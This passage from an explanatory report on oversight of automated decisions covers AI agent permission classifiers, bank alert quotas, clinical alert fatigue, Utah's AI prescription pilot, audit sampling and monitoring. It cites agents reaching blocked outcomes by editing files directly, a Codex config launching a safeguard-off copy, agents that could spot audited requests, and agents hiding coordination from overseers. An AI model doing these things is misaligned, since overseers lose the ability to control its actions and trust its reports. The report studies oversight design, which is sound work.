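The second check lets ten more bad actions through and avoids about 800 needless blocks. If a person has to review the flags, that may be a good trade even for someone who cares only about safety. At a minute each, the first check's 935 flags take more than fifteen hours to review, and the second check's 123 take about two. Only one in ten of the first check's flags is a bad action, compared with two in three of the second's. A reviewer would have to catch 89 percent of the bad actions flagged by the first check to match perfect review of the second check's flags.

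The 17 percent miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the ones a filter is most likely to miss.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had authorised. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

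Later versions use a newer model as the default classifier, and before a command that could destroy unsaved work, the classifier is given information on whether any exists. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement held on attacks that Anthropic never had access to, but Anthropic warns against treating the 7 percent as a miss rate for ordinary work, so it doesn't replace the 17 percent.

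### Actions that bypass the classifier

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions the researchers judged it should have stopped.

This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reached the classifier. The problem was worst in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 93 percent of the bad actions. When the command-line tool it expected was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing the underlying files directly, which it could do without trying to evade the check.

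Even on the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier blocked about 30 percent of the bad ones and 32 percent of the good ones, so on these tasks it was no better than blocking at random.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Reasonable people might also disagree with some of their judgments about what the user had authorised. But a filter's catch rate evidently depends heavily on the work it filters, and a team whose instructions are often vague shouldn't rely on the published figure. According to the current documentation, most edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier, although edits to certain protected files don't. OpenAI's reviewer has a similar gap, since it never receives actions that stay inside the sandbox.

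### Thresholds that follow the staffing budget

A filter can also get worse because the organisation running it has too few reviewers. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and they use software alerts to choose which transactions their investigators examine. At U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth largest, the number of alerts came to depend on the number of investigators. This account comes from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted as accurate when it settled the case in 2018.

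In 2004 the bank set its main scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, as the software vendor had recommended. Under such a quota, the threshold for an alert changes automatically. If suspicious activity doubles, a transaction has to look worse to reach an investigator. Although the bank was growing, it cut the quota from 1,500 alerts a month to 500 by 2009.

The stated reason for the cuts was to free investigators for more specific rules, which were better at finding suspicious activity. That would have been sensible if the bank had not also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice) for their wire transfers, and staff reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

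Internal documents from as early as 2005 described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". A memo from December 2009 projected that the bank would file 47 percent more suspicious activity reports that year than in 2007, with 15.6 percent more staff, or about 27 percent more reports per employee. It described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". Several months later, after a second memo, the bank hired two investigators.

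Naito proposes that overloaded institutions cap reviewers' hours and let a queue form. U.S. Bank also capped the work, but its limits kept many suspicious transactions out of any queue, so the backlog that might have drawn complaints was much smaller.

U.S. Bank had a test that exposed the problem. In below-threshold testing, investigators take a sample of items that the filter didn't flag and examine them as if it had. Each month, the bank's staff tested a few items that had fallen short of the threshold by less than 10 percent. By October 2009, 17 of the 47 items tested that year had led to a report to the government (36 percent, though given as 26 percent in the memo). *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, says the average share that led to reports reached 50 percent in the year to November 2011.

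Those rates are very high for items just below a threshold. If the threshold is in the right place, such items should be barely worth an investigator's time, but at U.S. Bank about half of them warranted a report.

Staff wanted to lower the thresholds but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold. In the small sample analyzed to support this claim, fewer than half did.

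A new compliance officer then ordered an end to the main quota. In February 2013 staff replaced it with a fixed score threshold, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The threshold appeared to be based on risk, but the number of alerts hardly changed. An auditor who read only the new policy would probably have missed this, so an auditor can also ask how an organisation chose its threshold and whether the number of flags has risen and fallen with the number of staff.

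When the bank later re-examined mainly six-month periods from 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports covering $318 million of suspicious activity that its limits on alerts had hidden. U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $613 million in total, according to a client memorandum from the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). The settlement also covered other failings, including the bank's delay in reporting a customer who ran an illegal lending scheme.

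### Exceptions that pile up

The list of exempt items can grow even if the thresholds stay the same. Suppose the refund shop exempts its regular customers from the filter, then exempts a product line with many genuine returns. Each exemption may be reasonable when the manager makes it, but people have little reason to revisit it because the items it covers are no longer flagged for review.

Claude Code users are granting more standing permissions through allow-rules. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any Python program. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, narrow rules still apply before the classifier runs and can let a destructive command through. For example, someone might allow every command that begins in a certain way without thinking of a dangerous option that can follow.

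Users also tend to add exceptions just after the filter has blocked them. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft a list of the servers and storage locations that the user trusts, and the user accepts or rejects the whole draft. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, since many blocks happen only because the classifier lacks information about which servers belong to the company, but it also makes exceptions accumulate where the filter has blocked actions. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

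An organisation can check what its exceptions let through by suspending them for a while. Claude Code has a setting that ignores all allow-rules for shell commands and sends nearly all of those commands to the classifier, which adds some delay. A team could switch it on for a week, look at what the classifier blocks, and delete the rules that had been letting bad commands through. An expiry date on each exception would also force someone to decide whether it is still needed.

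### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Flagged items can also get through if the person who receives them dismisses flags out of habit. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software that warns doctors about drugs that may be dangerous together. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of these warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

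False alarms are a likely cause. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how they can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also dismiss the warnings that matter. In *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, pharmacists overrode a median of two alerts per prescription, and as many as 89. All the drug-interaction alerts they overrode concerned severe interactions, but they gave a written reason for only 1.2 percent of them.

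AI agents could produce the same habit as they improve. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 actions reaching auto mode's classifier were bad, instead of 100. With both checks, it would flag about 40 good actions and eight bad ones, so five in six flags would be false alarms, even though the classifier had not changed.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study in which clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years. The researchers judged nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts to be appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about a patient's kidneys or age to be inappropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent.

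Clinicians keep responding to some alerts over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* tracked a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60 percent of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, and slightly more in the years between. The alert appeared only about nine times a week.

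Clinicians were also selective about which of these warnings they overrode. They accepted 40 percent when the patient had a record of taking such a drug before and, based on the study's counts, 96 percent for other patients. Perhaps they reasoned that someone who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. Whether or not that was good medicine, people who dismiss every alert by reflex would not produce such a large difference.

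The design of the alert matters too. At the Shanghai hospital, some flags are only reminders, and the hospital stopped 1 percent of the prescriptions that received them. It stopped 54 percent when the flag required the doctor to change the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and 97 percent when the flag required a change. The hospital may have reserved the stricter flags for clearer mistakes, which would explain part of the difference.

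The same system can create nominal approval. If a doctor gives a reason for keeping a prescription and a pharmacist is online, the pharmacist has 30 seconds to respond before the prescription goes out automatically. Of the 1,384 cases that went to a pharmacist, 295 timed out. Doctors can also overrule a pharmacist's objection. They rejected 60 of 220 objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead.

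To tell justified dismissals from habitual ones, a hospital can ask an expert to re-examine a random sample of overridden alerts of each type. The results would also show which alerts to remove. The hospital could also test for habitual dismissal by planting a few prescriptions with known errors among the flagged ones, but it would have to make sure that none could reach a patient.

### Testing below the threshold

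Reviewers who see only flagged items can also lose their sense of what is normal. About a quarter of the requests that reach the refund clerk are bad, compared with one in fifty overall. After a year, the clerk may become too suspicious of ordinary customers or miss a slow change in what ordinary requests look like. This effect has little direct evidence, but it follows from Bainbridge's argument that operators lose the skills they no longer practise.

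The shop could add ten unflagged requests a day to the clerk's queue, chosen at random and with nothing to identify them. The clerk would keep some experience of ordinary cases, and the shop would learn how often the clerk refuses good ones. It would also get an estimate of the filter's catch rate:

filter's catch rate = bad items flagged / (bad items flagged + s × items not flagged)

Here s is the share of bad items in the random sample. Suppose that over several months 0.84 percent of the sampled requests are bad. That implies about eight bad refunds among the 950 that nobody reads each day. The flagged requests include another 12 bad ones, so the filter's catch rate is 12 / (12 + 8), or 60 percent.

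U.S. Bank's tests couldn't supply this estimate, because they covered only items just below the threshold, which are probably worse than the rest. The tests could show only whether the threshold was too high, and they needed very few items to do so. A random sample needs many more items when the filter is good. In the example with 10,000 actions, the two checks together miss 17 bad actions among the 9,877 that pass, so a random sample of 500 would contain fewer than one bad action on average.

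Testing near the threshold can't find mistakes that the filter scores as harmless, though. The Shanghai hospital's software passed the children's nasal-spray prescriptions because its rule accepted the dose, so checking near misses would not have revealed them. It is therefore best to test a random sample as well. That sample should include items that skip the filter, such as edits inside a project folder, because those have no score.

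### A good filter or a tired approver?

The case for a filter is strong when the alternative is a person clicking through hundreds of prompts. In Anthropic's test, auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while human testers refused 13.6 percent. Suppose the classifier never flags some kinds of bad action but blocks 89 percent of the rest, while a person refuses 13.6 percent of every kind. The classifier would still stop more bad actions overall unless the kinds it never flags made up about 85 percent of the total. A careful person who catches 90 percent would do better than the classifier even if it missed no kind entirely, which is consistent with Anthropic's advice that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

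A tired approver has an advantage over a filter that a count of bad actions doesn't show. If a filter's rules don't cover a kind of mistake, it will probably pass that mistake every time, for every user. People are less consistent, so a person who refuses 13.6 percent of bad actions has about a 95 percent chance of refusing at least one of twenty similar ones, and a single refusal may be enough to reveal the problem. The 95 percent figure is too high because it assumes each refusal is independent, and someone who doesn't understand a command will approve it all twenty times.

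A random sample can provide much of this benefit with less work. If a reviewer carefully reads a random tenth of the actions the filter passes, and recognises the mistake on sight, the chance of finding at least one of the twenty is 88 percent. The organisation keeps the filter's higher catch rate and can also find mistakes the filter misses.

Someone must then act on what the sample shows. U.S. Bank's staff found the missed transactions and reported them to their superiors, but the bank cancelled the test. The Department of Justice asked a court to require the bank to meet with FinCEN every year for two years, explain why its staffing was sufficient, and list the independent tests of how it generated alerts.

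## Sampled audits and what a small sample can detect

A sampled audit, such as the refund clerk's morning check of 50 of the previous day's payments, can measure the agent's error rate only if the sample is large enough to include some errors.

### The chance of finding a rare error

Let p be the share of items that are bad and n the number of items in a random sample. Each sampled item is good with probability 1 − p, so all n are good with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

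chance of at least one bad item = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2 percent of refunds are bad, a sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one. If 0.2 percent are serious errors, such as paying thousands of dollars to a thief, the chance that the sample contains one of those is only 9.5 percent. The clerk would find no serious error on about nine mornings out of ten, although the agent makes two a day.

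| Sample size | Errors in 2% of items | Errors in 0.2% | Errors in 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 250 | 99% | 39% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 86% | 9.5% |

Small samples add up. After 30 days the clerk has checked 1,500 refunds and has a 95 percent chance of having seen at least one serious error, provided the agent hasn't changed in that time.

The formula also assumes that the clerk recognises every serious error in the sample. If the clerk recognises a fraction d of them, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1 − dp)^n. A clerk who recognises half of the serious errors has a 4.9 percent chance of noticing at least one in a sample of 50 refunds.

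Organisations often set the size of an audit as a percentage, but the chance of detecting a problem depends mostly on the number of items checked. If serious errors affect 0.2 percent of refunds, a 5 percent audit of 1,000 refunds checks 50 and will probably find none, while a 5 percent audit of 100,000 checks 5,000 and will almost certainly find some. In both cases, 95 percent of the bad refunds go unexamined on average.

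### What a clean sample rules out

If the clerk checks 250 refunds and finds no serious errors, the serious error rate could still be well above zero. The usual method is to find the highest rate that would produce a clean sample at least 5 percent of the time, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large samples the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

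If a review of 250 items finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2 percent. If a review of 1,000 items finds none, the limit is about 0.3 percent. To show with the same confidence that a harm affects fewer than one item in 10,000, an organisation needs to review about 30,000 items and find no cases. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, it needs to review twice as many.

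The items must also be reasonably independent. If 250 reviewed items come from 50 customers with five similar requests each, the sample covers much less variety than 250 independent items would.

### Utah's contract for AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by the health technology company Doctronic. Patients prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle. The system looks up their dispensing record and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it refers cases it flags as doubtful to a physician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4.

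State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals. Utah waived some of its rules for the pilot under a contract signed in October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The attached safety protocol sets out in advance how physicians will do less, which makes the contract an unusually clear example of planned step-downs.

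| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision by the AI | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision by the AI | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Afterwards |

Published accounts disagree about the first two rows. A spokesperson for Utah's Department of Commerce told MedPage Today, in an article that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions of each medication class. Nonalgorithmic reports the same. But the contract twice mentions the first 250 patients and never a quota for each class. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that Michelle Mello, a professor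 of health policy and law, also reads it as 250 patients.

The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so with a quota of 250 for each, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before phase two. The state may have adopted that stricter rule after signing, since its AI office can amend the protocol in writing. If so, physicians are reviewing many more prescriptions than the signed text requires.

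Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that Doctronic will sample 10 percent of cases in phase two. But the contract requires physicians to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase. Ten percent is the upper end of the sampling range for phase three.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, and Nonalgorithmic's November 2026 account doesn't mention a move to phase two. The contract was for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state has presumably extended it, since Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

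### The first results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. Fierce Healthcare reports that the first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91 percent of them. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97 percent of cases.

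The 97 percent figure makes the system look better than it is, because a second physician was consulted only when the first had not agreed, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would have a second physician review a random sample of the renewals that the first approved, to see how many the second would have stopped.

The 3 percent of renewals that neither physician approved deserve more attention. If each physician had objected to 9 percent at random, both would have objected to only 0.8 percent. The actual share was almost four times that, so some of these renewals probably had a real problem, or at least an obvious gap in the information.

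The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits from a high agreement rate. They don't appear to have approved everything by reflex, since they held back 9 percent of the renewals they saw. But nobody has published how long they spent on each case or tested them with seeded errors, so the share of errors they catch is unknown.

Doctronic also analysed the disagreements for the state, using a published scale of medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says the reported cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then.

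Nonalgorithmic cites newer figures from an investigation that the Utah radio station KUER published in October. According to these figures, Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they made up more than 2 percent of them. The state is now having ten volunteer clinicians check the company's figures.

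Physicians judged 31 percent of the AI's escalations, or nearly 9 percent of all cases, to be overly cautious. In about 2 percent of cases, the AI recommended a renewal that neither physician approved. The system therefore errs more often by escalating than by renewing, and escalating is the safer error. In its data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it.

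Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. Such a change would move the threshold for escalation and make the earlier reviews less informative, because the new version would approve cases that the version physicians checked would have sent to a doctor. A company that changes its system substantially should restart its count of clean reviews, at least for the kinds of case the change affects.

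### Errors that neither the AI nor the reviewer can see

Reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If that information leaves out a dangerous test result, the AI and both physicians can agree and all be wrong.

This is a real possibility in Utah, because the system relies on dispensing records and the patient's own answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record might add, including recent kidney and liver tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes showing that a hospital had stopped or changed a drug. Reviewers may catch almost no errors of this kind, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

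The memorandum argues that the missing records matter less because the drug list excludes medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine for thyroid disease and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic points out that safe use of both depends on blood tests. The memorandum also proposes laboratory checks for some drugs on the list, such as certain blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

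Its better argument concerns ordinary practice. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states may issue some emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. A fair comparison would therefore set the AI against both a doctor hurrying through a queue and one who examines the patient. But the memorandum concedes that missing information does the most harm in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

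The state's AI office decided against requiring a full record, partly because an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if a patient declines both.

### Why the medical board objected

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

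The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already safe because a physician approved every renewal. This answers the worry about phase one much better than the worry about phase three, when most renewals will reach the pharmacy without being seen by a physician.

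The state also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board voted unanimously to ratify the letter at a public meeting in May, although two public members explained why they had not signed it. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group. The state's slides for the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list changes to the pilot, including an independent evaluation and the removal of one drug.

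Other critics have focused on the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". Under the contract, the state agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI decides, so a prescription may carry the name of a doctor who never saw the request.

### Would phase three notice a problem?

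The first nine months averaged about 257 requests a month, so a review of 5 to 10 percent would cover 13 to 26 cases a month at that volume. If 0.2 percent of requests had serious errors, a month's sample would have a 3 to 5 percent chance of containing one. If the percentage applied only to renewals that the AI completed, the sample would be at most seven cases a month.

A random 5 percent sample would have had about an even chance of missing all 13 safety disagreements, and a 10 percent sample about a one in four chance. Under phase one, a physician sees such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

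Even the reviews planned before phase three would leave a lot of uncertainty about rare harms. If physicians reviewed 1,250 patients and found no serious errors, a serious error rate of up to 0.24 percent, or 24 in every 10,000 patients, would still be plausible. More volume would make the monthly samples more informative, but it would also expose more patients before the reviewers had learned much. Setting a minimum number of reviews each month, say 250, would avoid this problem. At present volumes that would mean reviewing nearly every case, which is reasonable for a service this small.

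### Random and targeted samples

The formulas above apply to random samples, in which every item has the same chance of selection. Auditors often prefer a targeted sample of the items that look most suspicious, because it usually finds more errors for the same work. At the refund desk, a random sample of 50 refunds includes one bad refund on average, while the 50 that the filter flags include 12.

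A targeted sample is a poor basis for estimating the overall error rate, however. If 12 of 50 suspicious refunds are bad, the shop can't conclude that 24 percent of all refunds are. If the sample turns up nothing, the agent may be good, or the auditor may have looked in the wrong place.

An organisation can combine random and targeted audits by giving suspicious items a higher but known chance of selection. Suppose the clerk audits three in ten refunds above $200 and one in fifty of the rest, choosing at random within each group. Each bad large refund found then counts as about 3.3 in the estimate, and each bad small one as 50. The shop finds more of the expensive errors and still gets an unbiased estimate, though finding a single bad small refund will change that estimate a lot.

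The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects most of the tax returns it audits because something about them looks wrong. It also audits a separate random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to pay.

The Utah Department of Commerce describes phase three as random sampling in its reply to the medical board. The contract provides only for "a structured sampling approach" and doesn't specify who picks the cases. If the company chooses them, the state can't be sure they represent the rest.

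### Audits that people can foresee

A random sample also protects against a party that changes its behaviour to suit the audit. Game theorists study this problem in inspection games, in which an inspector has a limited number of inspections and the other side gains by breaking a rule unobserved. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an early version about arms-control agreements in 1962.

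Suppose the shop hires a contractor to handle refunds with its own AI agent. The contractor is supposed to have the agent read each order history, but saves $2 per request by skipping this step. If the shop audits a request and finds that the agent skipped it, the contractor loses $98. Let g be the gain from an unaudited violation, L the loss from an audited one, and q the chance of an audit. Skipping pays on average when:

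(1 − q)g > qL, or equivalently q < g / (g + L)

Here the threshold is 2 / (2 + 98), or 2 percent. If the shop audits slightly more than 20 of the day's 1,000 requests at random, an honest agent is the contractor's cheapest option.

Now suppose the shop always audits the first 50 requests of the day. That is more than twice as many as it needs to audit, but the contractor can process those 50 properly and skip the step for the other 950, and the shop's records will show a perfect score. Raising the penalty to a million dollars would change nothing, because those 950 requests have no chance of being audited.

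Software can exploit a foreseeable test without anyone deciding to at the time. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised when the car was undergoing an official emissions test. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI agent that could tell audited requests from ordinary ones might likewise behave differently on each.

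A randomly chosen audit day can still become predictable. If the shop picks one day at random each working week and audits all of that day's work, the contractor knows after a Tuesday audit that Wednesday to Friday won't be audited. The shop can prevent this by deciding separately each morning, with a one-in-five chance of an audit whatever happened the day before. The contractor then can't use past audits to predict later ones, though some weeks will have two audits and some none, which may look untidy to a manager.

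The theory also explains why managers are tempted to cut audits that work. Suppose an audit costs the shop $10 and catching a skipped check is worth $50. A shop that judges each audit separately will think it worthwhile only if the contractor skips the check on more than 20 percent of requests. If the contractor never skips it, the shop stops auditing, and the contractor then starts to skip it. In the standard solution, the contractor skips the check on 20 percent of requests and the shop audits 2 percent.

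In that solution a heavier fine lets the shop audit less often but doesn't reduce cheating. The shop does better if it commits to auditing slightly more than 2 percent and keeps doing so even when the audits find nothing. A long run of clean audits may be the result of the auditing itself, so a manager who stops the audits because they seem unnecessary could bring the cheating back.

### Audit rates that follow the budget

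A sampling rate can fall a long way without anyone deciding that less checking is enough. GAO reported in 2022 that the IRS audited 0.9 percent of individual income tax returns for the 2010 tax year and 0.25 percent for 2019. IRS officials attributed the decline mainly to having fewer staff after budget cuts. Audit rates fell at every income level, but most for people with high incomes, whose returns tend to take more expertise to audit.

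If audits were random, a person who filed for ten years would have an 8.6 percent chance of at least one audit at the earlier rate and a 2.5 percent chance at the later rate. The true chances differ widely between taxpayers because the IRS targets its audits.

Neither rate would deter a purely calculating evader. The civil penalty for tax fraud is 75 percent of the unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself. If that penalty were the only deterrent, the formula above would require an audit rate of 57 percent. Most people pay anyway, partly because employers withhold their tax and send the IRS a record of their wages, which its computers can compare with the return. The IRS estimates that from 2014 to 2016, people failed to report about 1 percent of income covered by both withholding and substantial reporting to the agency, and 55 percent of income with little or no such coverage.

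A low audit rate is therefore less worrying where another check covers every item. It matters more for income that nobody else reports, such as a sole trader's cash sales, where a fall in the audit rate from 0.9 to 0.25 percent removes much of the remaining scrutiny. An organisation that cuts its audits of an AI system can ask whether another check still covers each kind of error.

### Rules that tighten inspection automatically

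Even a well-designed sample is of little use if the organisation ignores the results, as U.S. Bank did. Utah's contract allows the same failure. It names benchmarks for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety before moving to phase two, and the state can end the agreement at any time. But no result automatically stops a reduction in review or returns the pilot to an earlier phase.

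Factories have used stricter arrangements for decades. ISO 2859, an international standard for sampling batches of goods, grew out of the US military's inspection tables. The buyer chooses an acceptable quality level, roughly the worst average share of bad items that they will tolerate, and the tables give a sample size and the number of bad items at which to reject the batch. The standard also has switching rules, which tie the strictness of inspection to recent results. In the 1999 edition of its first part, the main rules are:

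| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Five batches in total fail under tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A long run of good batches, steady production and approval from the authority in charge |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |

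If the refund shop treats each day's 1,000 refunds as a batch and sets the acceptable level at 1 percent, the standard tables prescribe a sample of 80. The day fails if the clerk finds three or more bad refunds under normal inspection, or two or more under tightened inspection. To qualify for reduced inspection, the shop would need ten consecutive days with no more than one bad refund in each sample, and it would lose that status after a single failed day.

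| True error rate | Day fails, normal inspection | Day fails, tightened inspection | Shop switches to tightened within five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 19% | 2% |
| 2% | 22% | 48% | 30% |
| 5% | 77% | 91% | 99% |

A single sample of 80 gives weak protection, since nearly a quarter of days with a 5 percent error rate would pass. The switching rules compensate by using results from several days. They also make inspection harder to relax than to restore, because reducing it requires a run of good results and someone's approval, while bad results increase it without a meeting or a request for staff.

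Under a similar rule for Utah's third phase, the state could require physicians to resume reviewing renewals before they are issued whenever two of five monthly samples contained a renewal that two physicians judged unsafe. If 2 percent of renewals were unsafe and physicians recognised every one, monthly samples of 26 would trigger the rule within five months about two times in three. If the rate were 0.2 percent, they would trigger it only about one time in forty, so the state would still need much larger samples to detect rare harms.

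## Post-hoc monitoring and the harm done before anyone looks

In a sampled audit, someone reads items even when nothing seems wrong, whereas in post-hoc monitoring people look only when something attracts their attention.

Monitoring can limit the damage only if the system records what the agent did, something detects a problem and raises an alert, a person reads the alert, someone stops the agent, and someone repairs the damage as far as possible.

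Suppose the refund agent starts paying some claims twice. The log records every payment, a duplicate-checking rule sends an email, a clerk opens it, a manager switches the agent off, and the shop asks customers to return the money. But if the email goes to someone who has left the company, the agent keeps paying twice, even though the log is still accurate. An auditor who checked only whether the shop keeps full logs would find nothing wrong.

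A strong step in monitoring can't make up for a weak one. If the log captures 99 percent of duplicate payments, the rule detects 80 percent of those, a clerk reads half of the alerts the same day, and 90 percent of the alerts read lead to a stop, then about 36 percent of duplicate payments lead to a stop that day (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). Perfecting the log would hardly change that figure, while reading every alert the same day would double it.

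Even a complete log may be hard to use. Reid and colleagues list two ways groups of AI agents could defeat their overseers. The agents' messages to each other could drift into a form that people can't follow, or the agents could hide their coordination inside messages that look innocent.

### Counting the bad actions before the stop

The number of bad actions that get through depends on how fast the agent works, how often it errs and how long it runs before someone stops it:

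bad actions before the stop = actions per hour × error rate × hours until detection and stop

An agent that takes 200 actions an hour, of which 0.5 percent are bad, takes one bad action an hour. If a fault begins on Friday evening and nobody stops the agent until Monday evening, 72 hours later, it has taken 72 bad actions.

| Time until the stop | 200 actions an hour, 0.5% bad | 2,000 actions an hour, 0.5% bad | 200 actions an hour, all bad |
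|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 72 | 720 | 14,400 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| 35 seconds | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 |

Halving the delay before someone reacts reduces the number of bad actions as much as halving the error rate does, and it may be much easier. But a company that replaces one agent with ten has to react ten times as fast to keep that number the same.

The delay also depends on the kind of fault. If the refund shop pays out about $60,000 on a normal day, give or take $3,000, someone will notice by midday that an agent has started doubling every payment. Twenty extra bad refunds of $60 add only $1,200, which is within the normal variation. A monitor that tracks the daily total will therefore catch a breakdown quickly but may never detect a small, steady rise in errors.

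### Harm that can be undone, and for how long

The formula gives the number of bad actions, so the shop has to multiply by the cost of each one to find its loss. If the 72 bad actions are mistaken refunds of $60 and the shop recovers half the money, it loses $2,160. Reviewing all 14,400 actions from those 72 hours would have taken 1,440 hours at six minutes each, so monitoring is the better choice here, even with a three-day delay.

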